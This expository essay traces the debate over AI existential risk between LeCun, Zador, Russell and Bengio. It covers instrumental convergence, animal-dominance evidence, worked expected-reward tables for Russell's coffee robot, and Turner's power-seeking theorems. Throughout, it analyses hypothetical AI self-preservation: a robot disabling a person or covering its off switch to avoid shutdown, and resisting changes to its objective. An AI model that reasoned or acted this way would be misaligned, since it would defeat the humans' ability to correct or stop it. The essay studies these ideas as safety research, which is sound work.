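The objection is serious. Two fellows could both expect superintelligence in 50 years, with one putting the chance of catastrophe at one in three and the other at one in a thousand. Both would choose "more than 25 years", and Etzioni would count both as experts who see no threat. A third fellow, who expected a harmless superintelligence in 15 years, would fall outside his 92.5 per cent. Of the 80 respondents, 20 chose "never", the only answer that bears directly on the danger, because a superintelligence that never exists can't hurt anyone.

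### LeCun's drives and brakes

LeCun also told the Wall Street Journal that human-level AI was decades away (Castellanos, 2017, *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*). But he had another argument that did not depend on timing. In September 2015, in the BBC's *Intelligent Machines*, he called takeovers in the style of *The Terminator* or *Ex Machina* "not realistic at all". He said that because humans are the only intelligent beings we know, we struggle to imagine intelligence without human drives such as self-preservation, the need for food (which leads to a need for power) and the desire to reproduce. He saw no reason to build robots with them.

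This is close to Pinker's argument about alpha males, but one item on LeCun's list, food, helps the other side. If people want power because they need food, then power is an instrumental goal for them, at least in part. A machine does not get hungry, but it may need something else that power would help it get.

In February 2016 LeCun wrote on Facebook that a robot takeover would require many stupid engineering mistakes and no regard for safety. He compared this to building a 1,000-horsepower car with no brakes and an engine that nobody can turn off. He suggested that if someone did build a malevolent general AI, others could build a specialised AI whose only purpose was to destroy it. With the same computing resources, he argued, the specialised AI would win because the general one would have to spend some of its resources on taking over the world.

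Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, answered that the worried side agreed about the timescale of decades, and repeated his point about malevolence. He did not address LeCun's idea of a specialised AI, because LeCun had marked the post as not really serious. But LeCun repeated the idea later that year in answers on Quora, which City A.M.'s *Facebook’s AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat to humanity* reported. He also said there that we would have to be "very stupid" to let AI become an existential threat. His proposal depends heavily on the condition about equal resources. According to the instrumental claim, a machine has reason to gather more computing power than its rivals, and it may do so before anyone uses the specialised AI against it.

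In a 2017 interview with The Verge, quoted in The A.V. Club's *Facebook's AI head wants us to stop worrying about Terminators*, LeCun recalled that every press article about AI used to carry a photograph of the Terminator and said he was pleased that this was changing. He said machines were "not even close to a rat" in general intelligence. He acknowledged real dangers, but saw none in the immediate or even medium term.

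The same year, Russell disagreed with LeCun in Vanity Fair. LeCun later posted the passage in a 2019 Facebook thread, which was transcribed as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell called it "simply and mathematically false" that machines would have no reason to preserve themselves. He adapted Omohundro's example of a chess robot, arguing that a robot told to fetch coffee "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". Russell added that people had explained this to LeCun "in very simple terms", which LeCun took as being called stupid. LeCun replied in 2019 that he understood the argument but thought it relevant only if brilliant designers forgot all safeguards. Russell had claimed that "any goal whatsoever" would give a machine a reason to preserve itself, a stronger claim than Bostrom's, which applies to goals about the future and allows for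 exceptions.

### The interviews of 2018

For *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), the futurist Martin Ford interviewed 23 prominent figures in AI between February and August 2018, including Russell, LeCun, Hinton and Brooks. He asked each of them for the year by which human-level AI would have a 50 per cent chance of existing. Eighteen answered, and their average was 2099. Only the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2029) and Brooks (2200) let Ford print their names beside their dates, so the list does not show what Hinton thought. Russell declined to make a quantitative prediction but, when pressed, said he expected it in his children's lifetime. Machines still had to learn to understand language well enough to reason from a textbook, and to plan over long periods.

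By late 2026, some leading researchers expected human-level AI within two or three years, while others still gave dates around 2040. That year, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks retired his long tables of dated forecasts, partly because many things had gone in unexpected directions.

In the interview, Russell called those who dismissed the danger "denialists". He had collected 25 to 30 of their arguments and thought none made sense. He told Ford that saying we can just switch the machine off is like saying we can beat AlphaZero, a champion Go program, by just putting the white pieces in the right place. He suspected that some colleagues felt threatened by the idea of such a danger and looked for a reason to dismiss it. LeCun speculated about motives too, and wondered whether Musk, who wants to save humanity, needed another existential threat to save it from.

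Russell conceded that companies have a commercial reason to keep their products under control, since nobody would buy a household robot after one had cooked a family's cat. He proposed building machines that try to achieve people's objectives but are uncertain what those objectives are. If someone reaches for the off switch, such a machine can infer that it was about to do something unwelcome, so it has a reason to let them switch it off. Russell said that this could be shown mathematically in a simplified setting, and that the reason weakens as the machine becomes more certain of the objective. His proposal was also an answer to Ng, because people could do this research long before they knew how to build a human-level machine.

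LeCun told Ford that the wish to take over the world is correlated with testosterone, not intelligence. Ford countered with Bostrom's paper-clip argument, but LeCun found it unrealistic that people clever enough to build such a machine would tell it to make as many paper clips as possible. He also questioned the assumption that engineers must fix the whole objective in advance. People learn many of their values, and he thought we could train machines to behave as we train children. But children have some values built in, as he acknowledged, and they are weaker than their parents while they learn.

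He did not believe a machine as smart as a rat could suddenly become far smarter than people, because limited resources and other kinds of friction slow every physical process. He thought worrying about control so early was like worrying about brakes and seat belts before anyone had invented the engine, which is much harder to invent. The comparison assumes that the machine won't interfere with its own safety controls. Unlike a car, Russell's coffee robot chooses between plans, and Russell expected it to disable its off switch.

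## "Don't Fear the Terminator" and the Facebook thread, 2019

A year after the Ford interview, LeCun's remark about testosterone became part of a longer argument. On 26 September 2019, Zador and LeCun published *Don't Fear the Terminator* on Scientific American's blog network. LeCun posted a link on Facebook, and Russell, Bengio and others replied in the comments. Until then, the two sides had mostly answered each other in interviews and magazine articles.

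### The essay's argument

Zador and LeCun begin with Skynet and with HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that turns on its crew. Science fiction, they write, treats it almost as a natural law that a clever enough computer will do whatever it must to survive, which will probably include ruling over people. They ask why a sentient AI would want to take over the world and answer, "It wouldn't." Their argument has four steps:

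1. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. It supplies the means and not the goal.
2. Living things want to survive and reproduce because natural selection built these goals into their nervous systems as instincts.
3. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they did not need to evolve a survival instinct.
4. AI can therefore serve whatever goals people set for it, and people are unlikely to end up under its control by accident.

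"Don't Fear the Terminator" also explains why so many people expect intelligent machines to want to dominate. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence helped individuals gain rank and leave offspring, so we tend to confuse it with the wish to dominate. But intelligence does not generate that wish "any more than horns do".

The first step is Pinker's definition of intelligence, which Bostrom would also accept. The weak point is the move from the third step to the fourth. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, found a logical slip in the line printed under the essay's title, which says that AI never needed to evolve and "so" did not develop a survival instinct. Even if evolution always produces such an instinct, something else might too. Natural selection produced intelligence in animals, and engineers are now building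 it without natural selection. But they are doing so on purpose, whereas nobody plans to give a machine a survival instinct, so Zador and LeCun needed a reason to think that self-preservation would not arise unplanned.

The essay never mentions the instrumental claim, which is that a machine would seek to survive as a means to its other goals. Zador and LeCun come closest in their summary of the films, where the machine seeks dominion in order to survive, but they do not ask whether survival could also be a means to something else. Turner did credit them with one good question, which was why people, who choose a machine's objective, would choose one that rewards seeking power.

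Zador and LeCun acknowledged in the essay that AI could do harm. They expected armies to use it as a weapon, cited an estimate that it might eventually displace 47 per cent of US jobs, and warned of "unknown unknowns". They could imagine superintelligent robots fighting a third world war, though under human command.

### Elephants and orangutans

The essay draws its evidence from animals. Zador and LeCun suggest that if we had evolved from elephants or orangutans, we might associate intelligence with cooperation. They write that female Asian elephants live in tightly cooperative groups without clear hierarchies or matriarchs, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance, though males occasionally fight over them. Zador and LeCun conclude that seeking dominance correlates more closely with testosterone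 than with intelligence.

Field research in Sri Lanka supports the claim in "Don't Fear the Terminator" about hierarchies among female elephants. *Fission–fusion processes weaken dominance networks of female Asian elephants* (de Silva, Schmid and Wittemyer, 2016) compared females in Uda Walawe National Park with female African savannah elephants in Kenya.

| | Sri Lanka | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of close observation | 1,923 | 1,161 |
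| Dominance interactions recorded | 75 | 264 |
| Won by the older female | 56% | 59% |
| Won by the younger female | 19% | 8% |
| Between females of the same age class | 25% | 33% |
| Average yearly rainfall | 1,510 mm | 350 mm |

In an orderly hierarchy, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. The Kenyan elephants fitted this pattern better than chance would predict, but the Sri Lankan ones did not. Older females in Sri Lanka still won more often than younger ones, but the researchers found no clear matriarchs.

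Not everyone accepts this picture. A researcher quoted in Mongabay's *Asian elephant herds lack clear matriarchs, strict hierarchies* (2016) warned that elephants might establish rank through chemical signals, subtle postures or infrasound that observers miss. *Social Interactions in Two Groups of Zoo-Housed Adult Female Asian Elephants* repeats the older view that a matriarch, usually the oldest female, leads each group.

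De Silva and colleagues' explanation fits poorly with the essay's argument. Food and water are more plentiful and predictable in Uda Walawe, and no predator there seriously threatens elephants, so a female can avoid a rival instead of submitting to her. The groups lack a strict hierarchy because they are loose, whereas Zador and LeCun described them as tight. The Kenyan elephants were also female, so a difference between the sexes cannot explain their stronger hierarchy, which the researchers attribute to competition for resources.

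Gautam and Vidya (2023), in *Do food distribution and competitor density affect agonistic behaviour*, found much more conflict among female Asian elephants at Kabini in southern India. In the dry season, a reservoir there creates a grassland with at least three times as much grass as the nearby forests. Of 92 encounters between clans, 84 were hostile. An earlier project that followed three clans for three years in a neighbouring forest had recorded only one such encounter. The Kabini females also quarrelled often within their clans, but without forming a strong hierarchy. Zador and LeCun may therefore be right that these elephants lack clear hierarchies, but the elephants still fight when food is concentrated in one place and many rivals want it.

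LeCun had already used orangutans as an example in a debate with Tegmark at the World Science Festival, according to AiPT!'s *[WSF18] ‘Teach Your Robots Well’* (2018). He said they are almost as smart as people but have no drive to conquer, because they are not social animals. Tegmark agreed that the Terminator scenario was silly but stressed that intelligence is power.

Male orangutans are a poor example of animals without dominance, and "occasionally fight" is an understatement. Some adult males develop large cheek pads called flanges. *Flanged males have higher reproductive success in a completely wild orangutan population* (Scott, Banes and colleagues, 2024) reports that these males dominate unflanged ones and can displace them from females. Flanged males avoid one another or fight and inflict wounds. *Possible Male Infanticide in Wild Orangutans and a Re-evaluation of Infanticide Risk*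 reports that at the same site on Borneo, 81 per cent of the males that researchers had followed for at least five days had wounds from other orangutans.

The essay is more accurate about females, which rarely fight. But Marzec, Kunz and colleagues (2016) report in *The dark side of the red ape* that female Bornean orangutans tend to be intolerant of unrelated females. One female and a male partner attacked an older female for 33 minutes and killed her. Three years before publishing the essay, the same magazine covered the killing in *Deadly Orangutan Attack* as the first lethal aggression researchers had observed among orangutans.

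Elephants do show a sex difference, which *Males have more aggressive and less sociable personalities than females* found in semi-captive Asian elephants. But dominance among females is common in other intelligent animals. Female chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania have ranks, and the high-ranking ones reproduce faster, according to *Insights into human evolution from 60 years of research on chimpanzees*. Gorillas are another example, as *Female gorillas form highly stable dominance relationships* found. *The evolution of male–female dominance relations in primate societies* compared species and found that females won on average 82 per cent of their contests with males in solitary species and 92 per cent in species that live in pairs, but only 18 per cent in species that live in groups. An animal's sex is only a rough guide to its hormones, so these results do not rule out a role for testosterone,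 but they make it hard to believe that testosterone is most of the explanation.

People have drawn lessons about human nature from orangutans before. Kralick (2026), in *No More Sneaking Around*, examined 124 publications and found that an outdated account of sexual violence by unflanged males persists, particularly in writing about the evolution of human male aggression. Primatologists have dropped that account because flanged and unflanged males both use force, and both also mate without it. Zador and LeCun used orangutans to argue in the opposite direction, but they also oversimplified the animals' behavior.

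"Don't Fear the Terminator" adds that even among humans, those who seek power are "rarely the smartest among us". This would be true even if intelligence had no effect on ambition. If the smartest 1 per cent of people were as likely as anyone else to seek power, they would make up only 1 per cent of power seekers.

Better examples would not have closed the gap in the argument. A clever animal with no interest in dominance would show that intelligence can exist without a drive to dominate, which Bostrom and Russell already believed. It would not show how a machine that compares plans for completing a task would treat its off switch.

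### The coffee robot and LeCun's five replies

Early in the thread under LeCun's post, archived in Parlons Futur's *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio*, a commenter named Chris Rose asked what advantage superintelligence would give anyone in a fistfight. LeCun answered that heat limits how much computing power fits into a given space, and that energy and the speed of light limit communication. A smarter machine would therefore have to be larger and use more power, which would make it easier to attack. But a machine could spread over many sites, and then its size would make it harder to destroy.

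Another commenter objected that nobody can predict what a vastly superior intelligence would do. LeCun replied that a virus cannot predict what a person will do either, but can still kill one. The example shows that the less intelligent side sometimes wins, but it doesn't always, since people have eradicated smallpox.

Elliot Olds, another commenter, raised the instrumental claim that the essay had left out. He wrote that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown and try to become more powerful, "unless we do something special to counteract this". Olds said he had never seen LeCun address this directly.

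Russell then restated his coffee example as a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of step-by-step choice with states, actions, probabilities and rewards. The robot's only reward comes from fetching the coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a human will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell wrote that the robot "will necessarily press that button" as part of the best plan, without any hatred, desire for power or survival instinct. He added that nobody could answer this because it was "a simple mathematical observation". The conclusion depends on what else the model contains, such as whether pressing the button carries a penalty.

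When Bengio asked for a response, LeCun gave five:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, its "self-preservation instinct disappears" and people can turn it off.
2. Only unbelievably stupid designers would give a superintelligent and very powerful machine open-ended objectives without adding safeguards to them.
3. Only rather incompetent ones would leave out a way to add further terms later, when unforeseen bad behaviour appears. Education and laws do this for people.
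4. Physics limits the power of any machine, and its size and needs make it vulnerable to physical attack.
5. The specialised AI he had proposed in 2016 would defeat the first machine every time, given similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones.

The first reply applies only to tasks that end, so it does not cover Olds's stock trader, which can always make more money. Even under this reply, the coffee robot has a reason to protect itself until the coffee arrives. The second and third replies are about designing the machine well, and the last two are about defeating it if the design fails.

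LeCun and Zador had told readers of the essay that a machine would not want to take over, but in the thread LeCun was explaining how people would stop a machine that had a reason to resist them. He had held both views for years, and had written about cars without brakes as early as 2016. The two positions need different evidence. Biology may help explain where a wish for power comes from, but whether safeguards would work is an engineering question, and the essay's examples of elephants and orangutans don't help answer it.

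Zador also questioned whether killing people would be the robot's best solution. Unless the robot was all-powerful, he argued, killing people would be risky, because they might retaliate or build "protector robots" at least as well armed as the coffee robots. An all-powerful robot would have endless other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Zador thought that the scenarios in which killing everyone was the best strategy probably formed a set of measure close to zero, meaning a negligible share of all the possibilities.

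Russell replied sarcastically that, by this reasoning, 2 + 2 is not 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. In the particular MDP he had described, pressing the button was the best plan. He called the idea of armed protector robots "frankly terrifying", though he supposed that the NRA, the American gun lobby, would approve. Zador's force field avoided killing, but it created a robot that nobody could ever switch off, which was one of the things Russell wanted to prevent.

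Zador replied with a different arithmetic example. The numbers 642 and −638 add up to 4, but they are not a natural choice for someone asked to find two numbers that do. He suggested that humans think of killing first because it is one of our own main solutions. The comparison is incomplete because all pairs of numbers that add up to 4 are equally correct, whereas an optimiser scores its plans and takes the best one, however unnatural it looks to us. Zador's point about retaliation was stronger, because retaliation would lower the violent plan's score.

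Russell and Zador were partly answering different questions. Russell's example is enough to prove that a machine without a dominance drive can have a reason to disable people. Zador wanted to know how often such a reason would arise in realistic conditions, which a single model built to contain the button cannot show.

LeCun returned to his comparison with cars that have no brakes and made the thread's one direct attack on the strength of instrumental goals. He called them "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives", arguing that otherwise nobody could explain why orangutans and other non-social animals do not dominate. The evidence about flanged males counts against the example. He also treated instrumental goals as urges that compete with other urges, which may be right for an animal. In Russell's model, avoiding shutdown matters only as much as it improves the chance of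 getting the coffee. An orangutan that finds its food alone may have little use for power over others.

### Value alignment and Bengio's summary

Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, thought it would be odd to build a machine that can kill people or prevent its own shutdown without also giving it the priorities to understand that coffee is not worth a life. She asked why anyone would build machines that are not aligned with our values. Rossi granted that alignment was still a research challenge but expected a combination of symbolic reasoning and machine learning to help. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute argued that alignment might fail because there are too many caveats to write each of them into an objective, and because there is strong economic pressure to sell AI before it is safe enough.

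Russell replied to Rossi, "That's what we are doing, all the time." He meant the standard model of AI. His examples of bad objectives already in use included maximising clicks on social media and minimising total errors in labelling photographs. For the second, he mentioned Jacky Alciné, a Black programmer. In 2015 Google's software had labelled a picture of Alciné and a friend as gorillas. A system that minimises total errors treats that label as no worse than mistaking one breed of dog for another. Russell saw no hope of working out the right objective in advance and putting it into the machine, so he concluded that the field had to change how it did AI.

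Bengio then summarised the argument. LeCun and Zador held that it would be stupid to build in a dominance instinct. Russell answered that imperfect objectives, and the instrumental goals that serve them, could produce dangerous behaviour without one. LeCun and Zador replied that people would program in protective laws. Russell doubted that such laws could ever cover every case, and thought a powerful AI might exploit the gaps, as powerful corporations often act legally but immorally. LeCun and Zador then proposed defensive robots. Bengio inferred from the joke about the NRA that Russell thought these robots might make things worse, since they would carry weapons and could also have faulty objectives.

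Bengio thought the central question was whether people could handle value misalignment. He was not sure they could, but thought it reasonable to hope so. He wrote that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 per cent probability of success and Russell was not, though neither side had given such a figure. If the remaining 0.1 per cent meant extinction, the expected loss would be more than seven million lives in a world of over seven billion people, so two people could agree on the odds and still disagree about how much to worry.

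He also warned that even with good safeguards, someone might release a dangerous AI through stupidity or greed for power, a danger the others had hardly discussed. That would not require superintelligence. AI could also give more power to people and companies whose interests already conflict with the common good.

Zador accepted much of the summary and agreed that value alignment was important and unsolved. He wrote that new technologies often have surprising effects, such as books weakening our memories and better food production helping to cause an epidemic of obesity. He still thought that killer robots distracted people from more serious problems, but allowed that they might serve as a metaphor for all the frightening results of a powerful technology. LeCun objected to calling the defensive systems "military" and compared them to police with jurisdiction over AI systems only.

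### Facebook, oil companies and the law

Much of the second half of the thread was about human institutions. LeCun argued that humanity had been correcting misaligned values for millennia. Parents teach children how to behave, and legal penalties give people new instrumental goals, such as refraining from stealing to avoid punishment. Laws also restrain corporations and governments, which he counted as superhuman entities. He admitted that laws occasionally fail to restrain these entities, and he considered such failures a much more immediate existential threat than AI.

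This argument is in some tension with LeCun's remark about orangutans. If instrumental goals are weak, it is surprising that so much of the social order can rest on them. LeCun might have answered that this is why people are hard to control. He expected machines to be much easier to control, because engineers can change their objectives directly instead of using rewards and punishments. As in the Ford interview, he also wanted machines to learn part of their objective through training.

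LeCun's example of a corrected objective was Facebook, his own employer. He wrote that it had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier, and had limited the spread of clickbait. Russell thought the example proved his own case. Facebook had stopped because the objective was wrong, he argued, and the people who chose it were not stupid. He said the platform was not very smart but was very powerful because it reached billions of people. He considered it fortunate that Facebook could reset the objective, but assumed that the system was still optimising a fixed one within a company that maximised profit, so "we cannot switch it off". LeCun found the story unremarkable, since people take measures against bad side effects when they appear.

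Each was partly right. Competent people did give a system used by billions a bad objective, so such mistakes are hard to dismiss as unbelievable stupidity. They also noticed the problem and changed the objective, as LeCun said people would. The software did nothing to prevent the change, so the case doesn't show what would happen with a machine that had both a reason and the ability to prevent it.

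LeCun had also claimed that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell offered climate change as a counterexample, arguing that nobody created the corporation to endanger humanity, but it maximises a fixed objective. He said fossil fuel companies began planning for global warming five decades ago and ran a campaign that "outwitted the rest of the human race", winning in the real world although they lost the academic argument. Russell had just attended a US National Academy of Sciences meeting on ways to control the climate, such as reflecting sunlight away from the earth. He reported a consensus there that developing these methods was too dangerous because the companies would use them as an excuse to keep burning carbon.

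Russell said only that many people argue climate change is an existential threat. If they are right, LeCun's claim is false as he stated it. The comparison has limits, because an oil company consists of people who can be voted out, sued or persuaded. LeCun thought such problems had "nothing to do with AI per se" and belonged to law, economics and the control of complex systems. Russell drew the opposite lesson, that the law is unreliable when the optimiser is powerful enough to influence it.

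Russell also compared his concern with what economists call externalities, the harms that an objective leaves out. Governments can measure and tax pollution, but it is much harder to measure how far a system has manipulated people's preferences. Russell warned that a system trained by trial and error to maximise a fixed reward will learn to manipulate its users. He favoured keeping such systems away from people and building machines that leave alone the parts of the world whose value to us is unclear.

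Bengio agreed with LeCun that people have more control over machines than over each other, and hoped that machines could learn moral values more reliably than they could follow fixed rules. He suggested fining companies that harm the common good without breaking any law. But he could not rule out AI systems clever enough to defeat people's attempts to set their objectives. LeCun replied that people could then build equally powerful systems to set those objectives, and compared these systems to the discriminators in generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network, the generator, imitates real data such as photographs, and another, the discriminator, learns to tell the imitations from the real data.

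Bengio pointed out that discriminators tend to be biased. A generator trained against a discriminator that no longer changes usually ends up producing a single kind of output that the discriminator accepts. An AI that sets or checks another AI's objective might have similar flaws that the other could exploit. In 2019 Bengio took a position between the two sides, treating this as a research problem rather than a cause for panic. He liked Russell's idea of machines that are uncertain about what people want and act cautiously, but he also told LeCun that the two of them were describing something "quite different from the terminator scenarios" in the media.

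### Four points of possible agreement

LeCun also doubted that the discussion was worth having yet. Until someone had at least the beginnings of a design for autonomous AI, he wrote, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". Russell called this "a very weak argument". The instrumental claim covers any system that optimises a fixed, known objective, so we can see that there will be a problem without knowing how a future system will pursue its objective better.

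LeCun answered that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous. Engineers trained each system in advance to optimise an objective, and it then carried out its task "with no regards to the objective", so it had no way to depart from what it had learned. Systems that could invent new strategies existed only in games and simple simulations. This is a better objection than the one about angels, because it separates the objective used in training from whatever guides the finished system. An image classifier trained to reduce errors does not look for ways to reduce them further once it is in use. Turner later raised a related problem in a note on his review, calling it a misconception that a reward function specifies a system's goal. Rewards change the system during training, and what it then pursues, if anything, is a separate question. Russell's coffee robot avoids the problem because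 he defined it as a perfect optimiser.

Near the end, LeCun listed what he thought both sides might accept:

- Nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives.
- Objective functions must therefore be open to change.
- People must change them whenever bad effects emerge.
- There should be an easy way to train minor aspects of an objective through simple interaction, much as people bring up children.

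He thought they might still disagree about the risk of accidentally building systems with bad objectives that were "(somehow) un-modifiable" and powerful enough to threaten humanity's existence. With "somehow", he skipped a large part of the dispute, which was why a system might resist changes to its objectives. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, had a reason to guard its goal. Any reply Russell made to the list is not in the archived thread.

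In the thread's last comment, Bengio wrote that the damage from misaligned values was limited and local when the agents were individual humans. As people build more powerful tools and organisations, he argued, it becomes easier for smart agents to exploit flaws in their objectives, and each flaw can do more damage, perhaps to the whole of society. That leaves less time to notice a problem and react. His comment challenged the main assumption behind LeCun's plan, that there would be time to correct objectives as bad effects appeared.

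### How the thread survived

Ben Pace copied the discussion from Facebook to LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about AI were active. He fixed typos and formatting, and praised the participants for having "an actual debate about instrumental convergence, in a public space". One reader there concluded that the sceptics expected alignment to be easy, and control to be easy enough to make up for any failures.

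Press coverage followed within two weeks. The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019) reprinted Russell's coffee example and LeCun's five replies, and credited Pace. It also quoted the sceptical view of Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who had noted that robots still struggled with doorknobs. The article ended with the question of how much effort to spend on a theoretical problem that, by many expert estimates, had almost no chance of occurring.

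Turner was less impressed than Pace. He had spent the summer of 2019 trying to prove mathematically that instrumental convergence exists, and wished he had been months further along when the thread appeared. He called the debate "really, really confused" and doubted that anyone had significantly changed their mind. He thought the participants should have specified a model of the environment, stated which objectives they thought a machine might have, and then discussed how likely it was that seeking power would be the best plan. This would have brought Russell's proof and Zador's question about frequency into the same discussion. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of his review agreed that the thread was not especially insightful but valued it as a public record. Turner had kept his own detailed annotations in an online document, but lost track of it after his access to a university account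 ended.

Later work also took up the essay's evolutionary argument. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on how far natural selection can explain the development of advanced AI, cites Zador and LeCun for the argument and names instrumental convergence as one of two lines of reply. Boudry (2026) returned to the subject in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, using HAL's plea for its life. The summary of another version, HumanProgress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, addresses instrumental convergence, which Zador and LeCun had left out. It objects that the thesis relies too heavily on an analogy with evolved organisms, and that "properly designed" AI systems have conditional goals under outside control. Russell would agree about properly designed systems, but he and LeCun had disagreed about how hard they would be to design.

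## The coffee robot worked out with numbers

Russell called his coffee example "a simple mathematical observation", but nobody in the 2019 thread put numbers into it. Adding numbers shows which objections would change the robot's best plan and how large the risk or penalty would have to be. The figures below are illustrative.

The robot starts without coffee, near a person who can reach its off switch. Delivering the coffee is worth 1, and no other outcome has any value. If the robot goes straight for the coffee, the person has a 0.01 probability of switching it off on the way. It can also first press a button that disables the person, which reduces its reward by 0.001 for the time and energy used. An optimal robot chooses the plan with the highest expected reward, which is the average of the possible rewards weighted by their probabilities.

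Going straight for the coffee yields 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. Disabling the person first yields 1 − 0.001 = 0.999. The optimal robot therefore disables the person for a gain of 0.009, less than a hundredth of the value of a cup of coffee, even though survival and power have no value in the model.

The robot disables the person whenever *p*, the probability that the person will switch it off, is greater than *c*, the penalty for pressing the button. In Russell's own version, in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, there is no penalty, so the robot disables the person if there is any chance of a switch-off. With a penalty of 0.001, the robot does not disable a person who switches it off on one trip in 10,000.

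### Retaliation, penalties and longer tasks

Zador objected that people might retaliate. Suppose others stop the robot with probability 0.05 after it disables the person. Disabling the person then yields 0.95 − 0.001 = 0.949, less than the 0.99 for going straight, so the robot leaves the person alone. Even a 1 per cent chance of retaliation would deter it, because it had only 0.009 to gain from disabling the person.

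But suppose the person has seen that the robot is about to scald a child and is reaching for the switch, so that *p* is 0.5. Going straight then yields 0.5, while disabling the switch still yields 0.949. In this model, the threat of retaliation deters the robot only when the person is unlikely to use the switch, so it fails when people need the switch most.

LeCun's safeguard was an extra term in the objective. A penalty of 10 for harming a person lowers the value of disabling to −9.001, so the robot goes straight for the coffee. Any penalty above 0.009 would be enough. But if the robot can also fix a cover over the switch, which harms nobody and lowers the value by only 0.002, that option yields 0.998 and the robot chooses it. Its designers could add a penalty for that too, as LeCun said they would, but the robot might then lock the kitchen door. If the robot has few possible actions, the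 designers may soon finish listing the ones to penalize, but this becomes harder as the robot can do more.

A more general fix is to give the robot a reward of 1 for being off, to make up for the lost coffee. Going straight then yields 0.99 + 0.01 = 1, and disabling the person yields 0.999, so the robot leaves the person alone. But it could get the same reward by switching itself off immediately, without fetching anything. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier attempt by Nate Soares and others to design a robot that accepts being switched off. At best, that robot was indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

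LeCun also said that the robot's reason to protect itself ends when the coffee arrives. This is true in the model, because the robot can gain no more reward after delivery, so disabling the person would reduce its total reward by 0.001.

This depends on the task having an end. Suppose the robot has to bring a cup every morning for 1,000 mornings, and each morning the person has a 0.01 probability of switching it off for good. If it leaves the person alone, it delivers about 99 cups on average (0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ and so on). If it disables the person on the first morning, it delivers 1,000. The gain from disabling the person has risen from 0.009 to about 901, so neither deterrent is now strong enough. Disabling the person still yields 950 with a 5 per cent chance of retaliation on the first morning, and 990 with the penalty of 10.

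| Version of the model | Leave the person alone | Disable the person | Cover the switch | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cup | 0.99 | 0.999 | – | Disable |
| One cup, 5% chance of retaliation | 0.99 | 0.949 | – | Leave alone |
| One cup, penalty of 10 for harm | 0.99 | −9.001 | – | Leave alone |
| The same, with a switch it can cover | 0.99 | −9.001 | 0.998 | Cover |
| After delivery | 0 | −0.001 | −0.002 | Leave alone |
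| 1,000 cups, 5% chance of retaliation | 99 | 950 | – | Disable |
| 1,000 cups, penalty of 10 for harm | 99 | 990 | – | Disable |

The numbers support LeCun's first reply for errands but not for open-ended jobs. A designer can choose a penalty large enough for 1,000 cups, but only by knowing roughly how much the robot could gain.

### How often seeking power is the best plan

Zador had guessed that the situations in which killing everyone is the best strategy are close to a set of measure zero. Whether he is right depends on how likely each situation is. In the one-cup model, disabling the person is best when *p* is greater than the cost of the button plus the probability of retaliation. If we drew all three numbers at random between 0 and 1, that would happen one time in six. Zador was talking about killing everyone in the real world, where these numbers are not random draws, so this result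 does not refute him. But neither he nor anyone else in the thread gave another way to work out how likely the situations are. Turner complained about this in his review, saying that the debaters had fixed neither the environment nor the range of goals a machine might have.

Turner published his own answer in December 2019, less than three months after the thread. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) takes a Markov decision process (MDP) and removes the rewards, leaving only the states and possible moves. It then examines what an optimal agent would do under each reward function that could be added. The paper cites "Don't Fear the Terminator" among the works that attribute worries about power-seeking AI to anthropomorphism.

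They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure the power of a state, they calculate how much reward an optimal agent could collect from there under each reward function, and take the average. In symbols, the power of a state *s* is

(1 − γ)/γ × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*(*s*) is the most reward an agent can expect when it starts from *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, and E is the average over reward functions. The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay. *R*(*s*) is subtracted because the agent doesn't control where it starts, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

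Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is off stays in one state forever and receives that state's reward, which averages 1/2, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the one with the higher reward, which averages 2/3, so its power is 2/3. With ten states to choose from, its power would be 10/11.

The phrase "most reward functions" in the theorems also needs a definition, since there are infinitely many. Turner and colleagues start with any one reward function and consider every way of reassigning the same rewards to different states. Suppose a robot can end up off, in the kitchen or in the garden, and the rewards for these are 3, 2 and 1 in some order. There are six possible orders. Being off gets the 3 in two of them, so in the other four the robot has a reason to stay on. If it could end up in any of 1,000 places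 besides being off, being off would be best in only one in every 1,001 orders.

Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the options that follow one action contain a copy of the options that follow another, then at least as many reassignments favour the first action as favour the second. This holds for any starting reward function, provided the agent cannot reach either set of options some other way. They also proved that, for agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited time, most reassignments make it best to avoid any single state that the agent can never leave. Programmers often represent shutdown as such a state. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most look nothing like the game's real scoring.

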